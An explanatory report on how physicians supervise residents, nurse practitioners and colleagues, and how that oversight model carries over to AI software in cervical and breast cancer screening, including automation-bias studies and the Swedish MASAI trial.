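# Can physicians supervise AI systems? Clinical oversight of colleagues and of machines

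## How physicians delegate work and check one another

Clinical oversight is the rules and habits by which physicians direct, check and answer for medical work that others do. In a teaching hospital, much of the daily work is done by residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, and by nurses, physician assistants and technicians. A senior physician, called the attending in the United States, remains responsible for the patient throughout. Hospitals also check attendings' records before letting them practise, and an attending's peers may review the case when a patient is harmed.

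Hospitals, clinics and insurers now also hand tasks to AI systems. In this report, an AI system is any software that produces a clinical finding, recommendation or action, from an old rule-based alarm to a language model that writes advice. The usual safeguard is a physician who supervises the software. This role is modeled on how physicians supervise people, so it helps to know how that supervision works and how many errors it catches.

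### Doing, deciding and answering for it

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department at two in the morning with pain in the lower right abdomen. A first-year resident examines her and orders a scan. A senior surgical resident looks at the result and diagnoses appendicitis. Her department allows residents of her seniority to book the operating theatre after phoning the attending surgeon, so she calls him at home. He agrees, she books the theatre, and he drives in. If the appendix turns out to be healthy, the attending will have to explain the operation to the patient, to the hospital and perhaps to a court, although one resident examined her first and another made the diagnosis.

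The junior resident did a task, the senior resident had authority to decide, and the attending was accountable, meaning he had a duty to explain the decision, answer for any harm and provide a remedy. Delegation means giving a task, and sometimes the decision, to someone else while keeping some accountability for the result. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programmes in the United States. Under its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), the attending is "ultimately responsible" for the patient's care, while every physician shares in the responsibility for their own part of it. The two residents therefore still answer for the examination and the diagnosis.

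An attending who delegates work must supervise it, which means directing and checking it with the power to correct or stop it. Olle ten Cate, a researcher in medical education, has explained why hospitals need supervision. Patients deserve the best care, which experienced clinicians give, but trainees can gain experience only by treating patients. The American Medical Association's May 2024 brief *What does it mean to be supervised?* cites him and his definition of supervision, which ends with the words "from a position of being in charge". By this definition, someone who can watch the work but not stop it is not supervising. The brief adds that US medicine has no consistent standards for supervising physicians outside training programmes, and the most detailed rules concern residents.

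### Residents

ACGME classifies supervision by where the supervisor is and when they act. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is with the resident during the key portions of the encounter or follows it live by video or a similar link. Under indirect supervision, the physician is immediately available for guidance and can come to supervise directly, but does not attend or watch the encounter. ACGME calls the loosest level "oversight", using the word more narrowly than usual. At this level the resident acts alone, and a supervisor is available to review the case and give feedback afterwards.

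These levels of supervision can catch different errors. A supervisor in the room can stop a mistake that the resident has not noticed. Indirect supervision works only if the resident recognises the difficulty and calls. Review after the fact usually comes too late to help that patient, unless the harm develops slowly, so it mostly protects later patients.

First-year residents start under direct supervision. The programme director and faculty then grant more authority as the resident's ability allows, taking account of how complex the case is and how sick the patient is. Each programme must define when a supervisor has to be physically present and which events oblige a resident to contact the faculty, and residents must know the limits of their authority. The whole structure depends on escalation, which means handing a case up to someone more qualified. ACGME also wants faculty assignments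 to last long enough for supervisors to assess a resident's knowledge and skill. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026) proposes keeping the three levels of supervision and requiring every programme to have its own supervision policy. The policy would have to define how the programme judges readiness for conditional independence, how supervisors delegate, when residents must report on a patient, and which procedures need direct supervision.

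Payment rules give teaching physicians a financial reason to be present. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, pays a teaching physician's fee for work shared with a resident only if the teaching physician was present during the key portion of the service. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the conditions in *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*. A teaching surgeon must be present for all critical portions of an operation but may be absent while a resident opens and closes the wound. In an endoscopy, the teaching physician must be present for the entire viewing. For a scan, a physician other than a resident must read the images or review the resident's reading.

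Certain outpatient clinics have an exception for simpler visits. A resident with more than six months of training may handle these visits without the teaching physician in the room, if the physician directs no more than four residents at a time and has no other duties during that time. The physician must also review the history, examination, diagnosis and tests with each resident during the visit or immediately after it. The patient may still be in the building then, so the physician can correct wrong advice before the patient acts on it.

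### Entrustment, one task at a time

Years of training are a rough guide to what a resident can safely do, and educators have increasingly tied autonomy to specific tasks, called entrustable professional activities, such as caring for a well newborn or performing a caesarean section. When a supervisor has seen a resident do a task well enough, the supervisor entrusts the resident with it at a stated level of supervision. The supervisor may not entrust the same resident with another task that the resident does less well.

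Schumacher, West and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, describe such a scale in paediatrics. For most activities it has eight steps. A resident first observes, then works together with the supervisor, then works with the supervisor in the room. At the fourth step the supervisor is immediately available and double-checks all findings, and at the fifth only the key findings. At the sixth the supervisor reviews the findings from a distance, for instance by telephone. The resident practises unsupervised at the seventh step and supervises others at the eighth.

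In the same study, faculty committees at 23 paediatric programmes rated 1,987 residents on 17 activities between 2015 and 2018, producing 25,503 ratings. By the end of residency, at least 90% of residents were rated ready for unsupervised practice on only 8 of the 17 activities. For common behavioural and mental health problems, the figure was 58%. ACGME did not require programmes to use its own competency ratings, the milestones, to decide who advances, and residents who graduate can practise alone even on activities for which the committee would still have wanted supervision. The study's ratings are limited because each committee followed its local procedure, the 23 programmes had volunteered from a network of 132, and committees could not assess the resident in 14% of reports. Schumacher and colleagues also did not compare the ratings with patient outcomes. Still, the study provides a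 large body of evidence on physicians' readiness to work independently on specific tasks, and it does not support the idea that a diploma certifies all tasks equally.

Surgery has since adopted the method on a larger scale. According to the American Board of Surgery's *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)*, the board introduced these assessments in general surgery residencies in July 2023. Its *SAGES 2025 ABS Update* (2025) reports more than 525,000 of them by October 2025. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) describes them as "microassessments" that residents and faculty submit through a secure platform during the year, ahead of requirements for residents who apply to the board in 2028.

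Most entrustment decisions are never recorded on a form, however. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student about to take a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor has to decide whether to sit in or to judge the student's work from the summary afterwards, and might decide differently for a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. Supervisors often make such decisions implicitly and under workload pressure. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* likewise describes emergency physicians' trust in residents as a series of "usually tacit decisions".

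The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which assists physicians in legal difficulties, warns in *Delegation and supervision of trainees* (2021) that supervisors rely on clues such as a trainee's reputation, year of training, fluency in presenting a case, tone of voice and apparent confidence, none of which gives a full picture of competence. Competence in one setting also does not always transfer to another. A trainee who intubates patients readily in an operating theatre may be unable to manage the airway of someone in acute respiratory distress in the emergency department.

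According to CMPA, some trainees fail to call for help because they overestimate their abilities. Others know they need help but fear looking incompetent or do not want to wake a sleeping attending. "Page me if you need me" is therefore a poor instruction, because it leaves the trainee to decide what counts as need. The association advises supervisors to name the events that require a call, such as a new admission, a significant change in the patient's condition or an unexpected complication. This leaves less to the trainee's judgement, though someone still has to notice that the condition has changed.

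### Nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who diagnose, treat and prescribe. Physician assistants do much of the same work after a shorter version of medical training. Unlike residents, neither group is training to become physicians, so their supervision has no natural end point, and state law sets how much is required. Roughly half the US states let nurse practitioners work without a physician's involvement, in some cases after a probationary period. In the others, a nurse practitioner typically needs a collaborative agreement, a written contract with a named physician. It specifies which services and drugs the nurse practitioner may provide, when to consult or refer, how to reach the physician, and how often the physician will review charts. Physician assistants have traditionally worked under a supervising physician who delegates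 tasks within the physician's own field, although several states have relaxed this requirement.

The physician in such an arrangement is often in another building and sees few of the patients. The physician checks the work through chart review, reading all or a sample of the records after the decisions have taken effect. Missouri's statute, for example, has required the collaborating physician to review at least 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts every fourteen days, and 20% of those involving controlled drugs.

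If a physician reviews a random 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts, a mistake in only one chart has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample. A mistake that recurs in ten charts has about a 65% chance of appearing in the sample at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Sampling can therefore help detect habitual mistakes, but it misses most isolated ones. The reviewer also sees only what the nurse practitioner wrote down, so the chart won't show a symptom that nobody asked about. Several legislators and scholars nevertheless propose licensing AI systems under this kind of supervision.

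### Anaesthesia and the limit of four

Collaborative agreements tend to be vague about how much work one physician can oversee, but Medicare's payment rules for anaesthesia are specific. An anaesthesiologist may direct the anaesthesia for several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist, anaesthesiologist assistant or resident stays with each patient. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Medicare pays for this "medical direction" only if the physician directs no more than four anaesthetics concurrently.

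The cap comes with seven duties towards every one of the patients. The physician must:

- examine the patient beforehand
- prescribe the anaesthesia plan
- take part in its most demanding phases, including induction and emergence where they apply
- make sure that a qualified person performs whatever the physician does not
- monitor the anaesthetic at frequent intervals
- stay physically present and available for emergencies
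- provide the care that the patient needs afterwards

The physician must personally document having met the conditions, and may do no other work that would interfere with them. Four is therefore a maximum, and the duties often allow fewer. Even two patients are a problem if they are anaesthetised at the same minute in different theatres, because the physician has to take part in both inductions.

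This is a condition of payment, and an anaesthesiologist who takes on a fifth case commits no offence. Medicare then pays a lower fee and treats the work as "medical supervision", which involves the physician less than medical direction does, according to *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims. Unlike most forms of oversight, the rule links the number of cases to a list of things the supervisor must do for each, so anyone can see when the supervisor has too many.

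### Checks on fully trained colleagues

Once a physician has finished training, nobody stands in the room. The checks happen before the physician starts work and after cases have closed.

In credentialing, the hospital first verifies the applicant's degree, licence, specialty training, board certification and history of malpractice claims. It then grants privileges, which are permissions to perform specific procedures. A general surgeon may receive privileges for gallbladder removal but not for liver transplants. Like entrustment, privileging is done task by task, but it relies more on certificates and case counts than on watching the physician work.

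Hospitals long revisited those decisions mainly at reappointment, about every two years. In 2007 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, introduced two kinds of review. In ongoing professional practice evaluation, the hospital continuously gathers data on each physician, such as complications and readmissions, and a department head reviews them at regular intervals. In focused professional practice evaluation, colleagues observe one physician or read that physician's charts closely for a limited period, because the physician is new, wants an additional privilege or has given cause for concern.

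The ongoing data are based on small numbers of cases. A surgeon who does a certain operation 20 times a year and has a true complication rate of 10%, twice that of her colleagues, has about one chance in eight of a year with no complications (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). In such a year, her figures look better than her colleagues' average.

Departments in teaching hospitals also hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where the physician who treated a patient presents a death or complication and colleagues question the decisions that led to it. The conferences are for learning, and discipline is handled separately. Radiologists can check one another's work more easily than physicians in other specialties, because a scan, unlike a bedside examination, remains available for someone else to read. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who compares a new scan with an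 older one also scores the colleague's earlier report, on a scale that runs from agreement to an error that a radiologist should usually avoid. The score arrives months or years after the report. In double reading of screening mammograms, which is common in Europe, a second reader examines the images before the result goes out.

Serious cases go to a peer review committee. Peer review is the assessment of a physician's work by other physicians, usually after the fact and from records. In the hospital version that Weiss and Richman describe in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, a committee of physicians, supported by nurses, safety experts and lawyers, reviews bad outcomes and looks for gross departures from the community's usual standard of practice. The committee may drop the matter or recommend, through the hospital's medical executive committee, that the governing body withdraw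 the physician's privileges. The structure, procedure and reasons for review vary widely between hospitals, but generally a patient has to come to harm first, so harmless errors seldom reach the committee. Weiss and Richman estimate that peer review covers perhaps a few dozen adverse outcomes a month, while the software that screens medication orders in the same hospital checks thousands of entries a day.

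Reviewers run legal risks, because a physician who loses privileges may sue them. Timothy Patrick, a physician in Oregon, sued William Burget and the Astoria Clinic under antitrust law, claiming that competitors had used peer review to drive him out. Weiss and Richman report that he received $2.2 million and link the case to the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. Under that Act, reviewers do not owe damages if they reasonably believed that their action would further the quality of care and that the facts warranted it, made a reasonable effort to establish those facts, and gave the physician notice and a fair hearing. This protection does not cover civil rights claims. The Act also created the National Practitioner Data Bank, to which hospitals must report any restriction of a physician's privileges that lasts more than 30 days, so that a physician who loses privileges in one state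 cannot start again in another without a record of the loss.

Confidentiality has a separate basis, mostly in state law. A patient who sues for malpractice generally cannot obtain the committee's files, including any admissions of error. Supporters of secrecy argue that physicians will speak candidly about a mistake only if their words cannot be used in court. But secrecy also tends to keep lessons inside one hospital, and the patient, who has the most reason to want an explanation, gets none from this process. Weiss and Richman report complaints of bias in both directions. Unpaid committee members hesitate to end the career of a friend or of a colleague who refers patients to them, and occasionally a group of physicians uses a "sham" review against a competitor. Immunity for reviewers who act in good faith makes people more willing to serve, but it does little to prevent leniency toward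 a friend, because a lenient reviewer may also be acting in good faith.

### How far reviewers agree

Peer review assumes that a competent physician can tell good care from bad by reading another physician's chart. One test of this assumption is to give the same charts to several reviewers and measure how often they agree. But the raw rate of agreement overstates the reviewers' reliability. Most care is acceptable, so two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, even without reading the charts. Researchers therefore report kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance.

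Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 cases. Each approves 85 of them, and their verdicts match on 90. If both had handed out approvals at random at that rate, they would both approve 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases and both reject 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so chance alone gives 74.5% agreement. Kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that it could have been:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 ≈ 0.61

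A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The statisticians Landis and Koch labeled values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, those up to 0.60 moderate and those up to 0.80 substantial. These labels are generous. Agreement in the example counts as "substantial", though the reviewers both reject the same 10 cases and each rejects 5 more that the other approves. When one reviewer rejects a physician's care, there is therefore a one-in-three chance that the other would have approved it.

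Actual reviewers did worse in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, in which 30 physicians rated 319 cases with an overall kappa of 0.28. Across all possible pairs of reviewers, the median kappa was 0.26 and the range was −0.07 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.62. At the approval rates in the example above, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that the second reviewer confirms only about 39% of the first one's rejections. Ratings were not significantly linked to years in practice, earlier work as a peer reviewer, past litigation or attitudes to patient safety. Thirty reviewers are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result does not suggest that experienced reviewers agree more with one another.

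Several university hospitals in the Netherlands review the records of patients who died during their stay. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a Dutch study, found that reviewers could reproducibly identify harm from care, but could not reproducibly judge whether it was preventable. A committee that wants to hold someone responsible needs the judgement about preventability. The study also notes that the professionals concerned commonly dispute the verdict and neglect to examine the case.

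Results from a neighbouring field are similar. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, physicians used a structured manual with set criteria to review colleagues' reports on whether people were fit to work. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.39, well below the 0.7 that usually counts as good. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* notes that reliability coefficients in peer review are often below 0.7, and that a single reviewer would be enough only if individual assessments were highly reliable.

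The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one. With the kappa of 0.28 as an approximation of *r*, a hospital would need six reviewers per chart to reach a reliability of 0.7, and few hospitals could spare that many physicians.

Re-reading scans is a cleaner test, since both readers look at the same image. *CT in Adults* (Wu and colleagues, 2014) pooled 58 studies that compared first and second readings of CT scans. The readings differed in 7.7% of scans, and in 2.4% the difference was major. In *Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography* (Abujudeh and colleagues, 2010), three experienced radiologists re-read a small sample of scans without seeing the earlier reports. They found major discrepancies with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. The two papers' figures are not strictly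 comparable, because abdominal scans are difficult to read and studies define "major" differently. A second reader who can see the first report also probably tends to agree with it. If so, the low discrepancy rates in routine re-reading overstate how well the check works.

Even so, the same paper on peer training cites evidence that peer review improves care when reviewers systematically feed the results back, and a reviewer who is inconsistent on borderline cases can still spot a gross error. But if two physicians cannot agree on which decisions were wrong, no count of the errors either of them catches can be very exact, whether they are reviewing colleagues or software.

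### What the arrangement takes for granted

Two phrases from engineering now commonly describe a supervisor's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as when a physician countersigns a medical student's order before the nurse acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene, much as an anaesthesiologist supervises four operating theatres. Both arrangements depend on conditions that physicians rarely spell out, because human juniors meet them more or less by default.

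A physician who supervises a colleague's work could do the task herself. An attending surgeon can effectively correct a trainee during an appendectomy because she has removed many appendixes and can take over the operation. A family doctor who relies on software to interpret images she cannot read can check little more than that a report exists and carries the right patient's name.

The supervisor can also ask for reasons. "Why do you think it is her appendix?" is an ordinary question on a ward round, and the attending can learn as much from a halting answer as from a wrong one. Weiss and Richman write that peer review needs self-reflection, accurate recollection and thoughtful interrogation, among other things, to work. A language model will give reasons on request, but they may not describe how it reached its output, and they are fluent whether the output is right or wrong. CMPA warns that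 supervisors judge residents by confidence and presentation, a habit that would make it hard for them to discount a model's fluency.

Indirect supervision also assumes that the junior calls when unsure. Juniors do not always do so, for the reasons that CMPA lists, but a resident who feels uneasy about a patient can call even without being able to name the problem. Software escalates a case when the case meets a condition that the developers set or trained into it, so it may not escalate a case outside the range they foresaw.

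AI systems can also produce more work than a physician has time to check. ACGME limits residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and a resident sees patients one at a time. Medicare's limits of four residents and four anaesthetics assume juniors who work at that pace, but software can work much faster. A physician who gives two minutes to each of 1,000 outputs needs more than 33 hours, and the obvious way to save time is to trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence is reason to reject it. It is hard to resist when the machine is usually right, because long runs of correct outputs give the reviewer little practice in finding the wrong ones.

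Finally, the person being supervised can face sanctions. A resident may have to repeat a year, and an attending may lose privileges, be reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank or face a lawsuit. These risks make people careful when nobody is watching, which is most of the time under indirect supervision and nearly all of the time among colleagues. A hospital can switch software off, and a patient can sue the manufacturer or the physician who relied on it. But the software itself has no licence, income or reputation to lose, so its reliability has to come from design and testing.

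## Cancer screening: software as the second reader

Screening programmes examine many people who feel well in order to find the few with a tumour or an early sign of one. In mammography, radiologists typically find about five cancers in every thousand women. They therefore spend most of the day reading normal images, and they sometimes overlook an abnormal one. Laboratories and hospitals have long used second readings to catch such mistakes. Since the 1990s they have used software for part of the reading, first for cervical smears and then for mammograms, so there is a longer record of software's errors here than in most of medicine.

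### A daily limit for people who read smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines the slide under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing suspicious, the laboratory normally reports a negative result without a physician examining the slide.

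In 1987 the journalist Walt Bogdanich reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that overworked screeners paid by the slide were missing cancers in some US laboratories. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the following year. The federal regulation, reproduced by OMB.report, prohibits anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The laboratory's technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must also set a limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. Under the regulation, as quoted in Roberson (2012), the 100-slide limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

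The limit of 100 applies to a working day of at least eight hours, which leaves 4.8 minutes per slide. Gutierrez (2016), writing for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Cytology Workload Issues*, acknowledged that the number came from expert consensus. Other authorities have set lower limits. PathologyOutlines lists 80 slides a day for Canada, 70 for Australia, 25 to 50 for Italy and 32 for the United Kingdom. In New York State, which has its own laboratory standards, Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) contain a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides.

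The supervisor bases each screener's personal limit on two checks. In the first, the supervisor compares their own findings with the screener's on the slides that the screener referred to them. In the second, the laboratory re-examines at least 10% of the slides that the screener called negative. The Wadsworth Center (2016) proposed that laboratories draw these slides at random from the whole caseload and include patients at increased risk of cervical cancer. The slides count towards the daily limit of whoever re-examines them, so a laboratory cannot give this work to people who have already read a full day's slides.

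Like sampling a nurse practitioner's charts, a 10% re-examination can reveal that a screener often misses abnormal cells, and the supervisor can then lower her workload limit. It does little for the patients, because it leaves about nine out of ten missed slides undetected.

### Slides that nobody looks at

The first screening software re-read slides that people had already called negative. One such program, PAPNET, left the US market because each additional abnormal case cost too much to find, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009). Its competitor AutoPap, later renamed FocalPoint, started in the same role, but in 1998 the FDA approved it to read slides before any person did.

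FocalPoint scans a slide, scores selected fields and combines the scores into a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of a significant abnormality. The laboratory may report the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of those successfully processed, as negative and archive them without human review. In this report's terms, the software acts autonomously on those slides. Cytotechnologists read the other 75%, which the software ranks by suspicion. The software also selects at least 15% of the negatives for a second human reading, more than the 10% that CLIA requires. FDA's original approval excluded slides the laboratory had designated high-risk.

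MAVARIC, an English trial, compared how well this kind of automation and manual reading detected moderate or severe precancerous changes, which often need treatment. In routine screening samples, fewer than 1% of these changes were on slides that the software had marked for no further review. Yet automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. Most of the missed cases were therefore on slides that a person had looked at with the software's help. Either the software had not selected the abnormal cells, or the person had seen them and judged them harmless.

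### Half a slide

In the assisted method, the software chooses which parts of the slide, called fields, the cytotechnologist looks at first. FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System for this in 2003 and a version of FocalPoint in 2008. ThinPrep presents 22 fields per slide and FocalPoint presents 10. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal in them and the sample is adequate, she classifies the slide as negative. She examines the whole slide if she sees something abnormal, if the sample is inadequate, or if the software fails to select any fields. Pantanowitz and colleagues report that the assisted method reduces the area reviewed on a negative slide by about 70%.

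Reading became faster, and the daily limit had to be redefined. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, recounts that the manufacturers' original instructions allowed 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. By 2010, government inspectors had found that laboratories were miscounting their workload, and that both devices had trouble with unsatisfactory samples and certain types of abnormal cell. FDA responded that year with a common formula. A slide read only in the selected fields counts as half a slide, a full manual reading as one, and selected fields followed by a full reading as one and a half:

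0.5 × (selected fields only) + 1.5 × (selected fields, then full reading) + 1 × (full reading only) ≤ 100

A slide read only by its selected fields counts as half a slide toward the screener's allowance of 100, and one that she also examines in full counts as one and a half. If she reads 60 slides the first way and 20 the second, she has used 30 + 30 = 60 of her allowance. A screener who never sees anything suspicious can read 200 slides, at 2.4 minutes each. A doubtful cell triples the slide's share of the allowance, so a screener under pressure to finish has a reason to decide that the cell is normal.

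There has been a long dispute over whether the formula leaves enough time for each slide. In 2011, a taskforce of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a maximum of 70 slides a day. An article in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, argued that accuracy depends on time, so faster reading cancels out the sensitivity gained from the software. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 cytotechnologists. Gutierrez reported that the median times for full manual readings roughly matched the old limit of 100 slides a day, but that the limit might have to be lower to suit the slowest quarter of screeners. He proposed that the software measure each person's speed and calculate an individual limit. That limit would be based on how fast a screener works, which is easier to measure than how much she misses.

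The newest system, Hologic's Genius, shows the screener even less of the slide. The company announced its US clearance in February 2024, according to MLO's *Hologic announces FDA-cleared digital cytology system* (2024). Genius photographs the whole slide, which may hold 100,000 cells, and uses a neural network to pick 30 images of cells or cell clusters, with up to 30 more on request. The cytotechnologist must look through the whole gallery and can move around the full image. If doubt remains, she goes back to the glass slide. Each case counts as half a slide.

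FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* compares reading slides with Genius to reading them manually. With each method, readers made 2,127 readings of slides that an expert panel had judged abnormal. They called the slide normal in 177 readings with Genius (8.3%) and 210 manual readings (9.9%). They missed severe precancerous changes in 23 of 762 readings with each method. They called cancers normal in 4 of 96 readings with Genius and 1 of 96 manual readings, too few to establish a difference. Readers also raised more false alarms with Genius, reporting at least a low-grade lesion in 3.3% of readings of normal slides, compared with 1.8% when reading manually.

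Hologic also timed 12 cytologists, whose median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. FDA found almost no relation between speed and sensitivity, but 12 people are too few to rule one out. More than a third of the slides in the study were abnormal, and screeners who expect abnormalities that often will probably stay more alert than those in a routine laboratory, where abnormal slides are much rarer. FDA still holds qualified cytologists and pathologists responsible for ensuring that their interpretation is valid.

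### Why a second reader helps, and when

Suppose each of the two radiologists in a European double reading misses 20% of cancers. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, together they will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reader defers to the first, together they will still miss 20%, and the programme will have paid for a second reading that finds no additional cancers.

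Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Two readers with the same miss rate *p* both miss a proportion

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. With *p* = 0.2 and a correlation of only 0.25, both miss 8% of cancers, twice as many as with independent readers. Some correlation is unavoidable, because dense breast tissue hides a tumour from everyone. The rest depends on how the clinic organises the reading. A second reader who does not know the first one's opinion can disagree more freely, and a programme can keep that information from her at little cost.

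A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, independently of the other, and the clinic recalls everyone either reader flags, it recalls nearly 6% of healthy women. Programmes therefore send disagreements to a third reader or a consensus meeting, but this can also dismiss a cancer that only one reader saw.

People and software can also make the same mistakes. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study in which experienced physicians judged during colonoscopy whether a polyp was of a kind that can become cancer. The physicians were right 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When they agreed, accuracy was 78.1%. If their errors on this yes-or-no question had been independent, accuracy when they agreed should have been about 88% (0.752 × 0.716 divided by the probability that they agree,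 0.609). A physician who took the software's agreement as independent confirmation would have been overconfident.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

US clinics mostly have a single radiologist read each mammogram, so software that could act as the second reader was appealing. FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammography in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2002. The radiologist was supposed to read the images alone, then display the program's marks and look again at the marked spots. The marks were meant only to add findings, so she was not supposed to drop a suspicious finding because the program hadn't marked it.

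This sequence protects the first reading if radiologists follow it, but they then have many marks to dismiss. Early programs placed an average of about two marks on each examination. At that rate, screening a thousand women yields about 2,000 marks and four or five cancers, and the radiologist has already seen most of those cancers.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The share of cancers found (sensitivity) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been chance. The number of cancers found per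 thousand women barely changed.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) answered much of the possible objection that radiologists were still getting used to the software and that film mammography was on its way out. The study covered digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had worked both ways, and they were significantly less sensitive when they used the software. The comparison within this group is more informative because it removes differences between radiologists, although the clinics and patients could still have differed.

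It is not certain why a program that only adds marks would make any radiologist miss more cancers. The most likely explanation is that some radiologists came to rely on it, reading less carefully the first time or taking an unmarked image as reassuring. Neither study can confirm this, because neither recorded what the radiologists looked at or in which order.

### Wrong suggestions on purpose

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the effect directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which run from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

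| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. Experience made a difference only when the software was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time in those cases. A hospital that judged its radiologists by their results with a mostly reliable system would not learn which of them could catch the system's errors.

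The experiment probably exaggerates the harm in practice. The radiologists were not deciding about real patients, and three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than a good modern system would get wrong. Choosing a neighbouring category also counted as an error, although it would not always change the woman's care. But rarer errors can be harder to catch. The results also cast doubt on the common defence of screening software that a radiologist always makes the final decision, because radiologists made every final decision in this experiment.

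### The Swedish trial

Older detection programs used features that engineers defined by hand. Newer programs learn from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes and are considerably more accurate. The best evidence on how they perform with radiologists comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. It compared AI-supported reading with the country's standard double reading, a stronger comparison than the single reading in the US studies.

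In the AI group, the software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious findings for them, as Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* describes. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In both groups, radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman.

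Most of the saving follows from the score. If a tenth of examinations get two readings and the rest get one, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises interim results with a similar reduction of 44%, along with 29% more cancers detected. Most of the additional cancers were invasive. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) puts the increase in invasive tumours detected at 25%.

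More detection is not proof of better screening, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These include the cancers that readers overlooked and those that grew too quickly for any reader to find in time. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the numbers as 105,934 women randomised and 19 excluded. The final results were:

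| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading does not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its aim. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following", but the difference was 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance.

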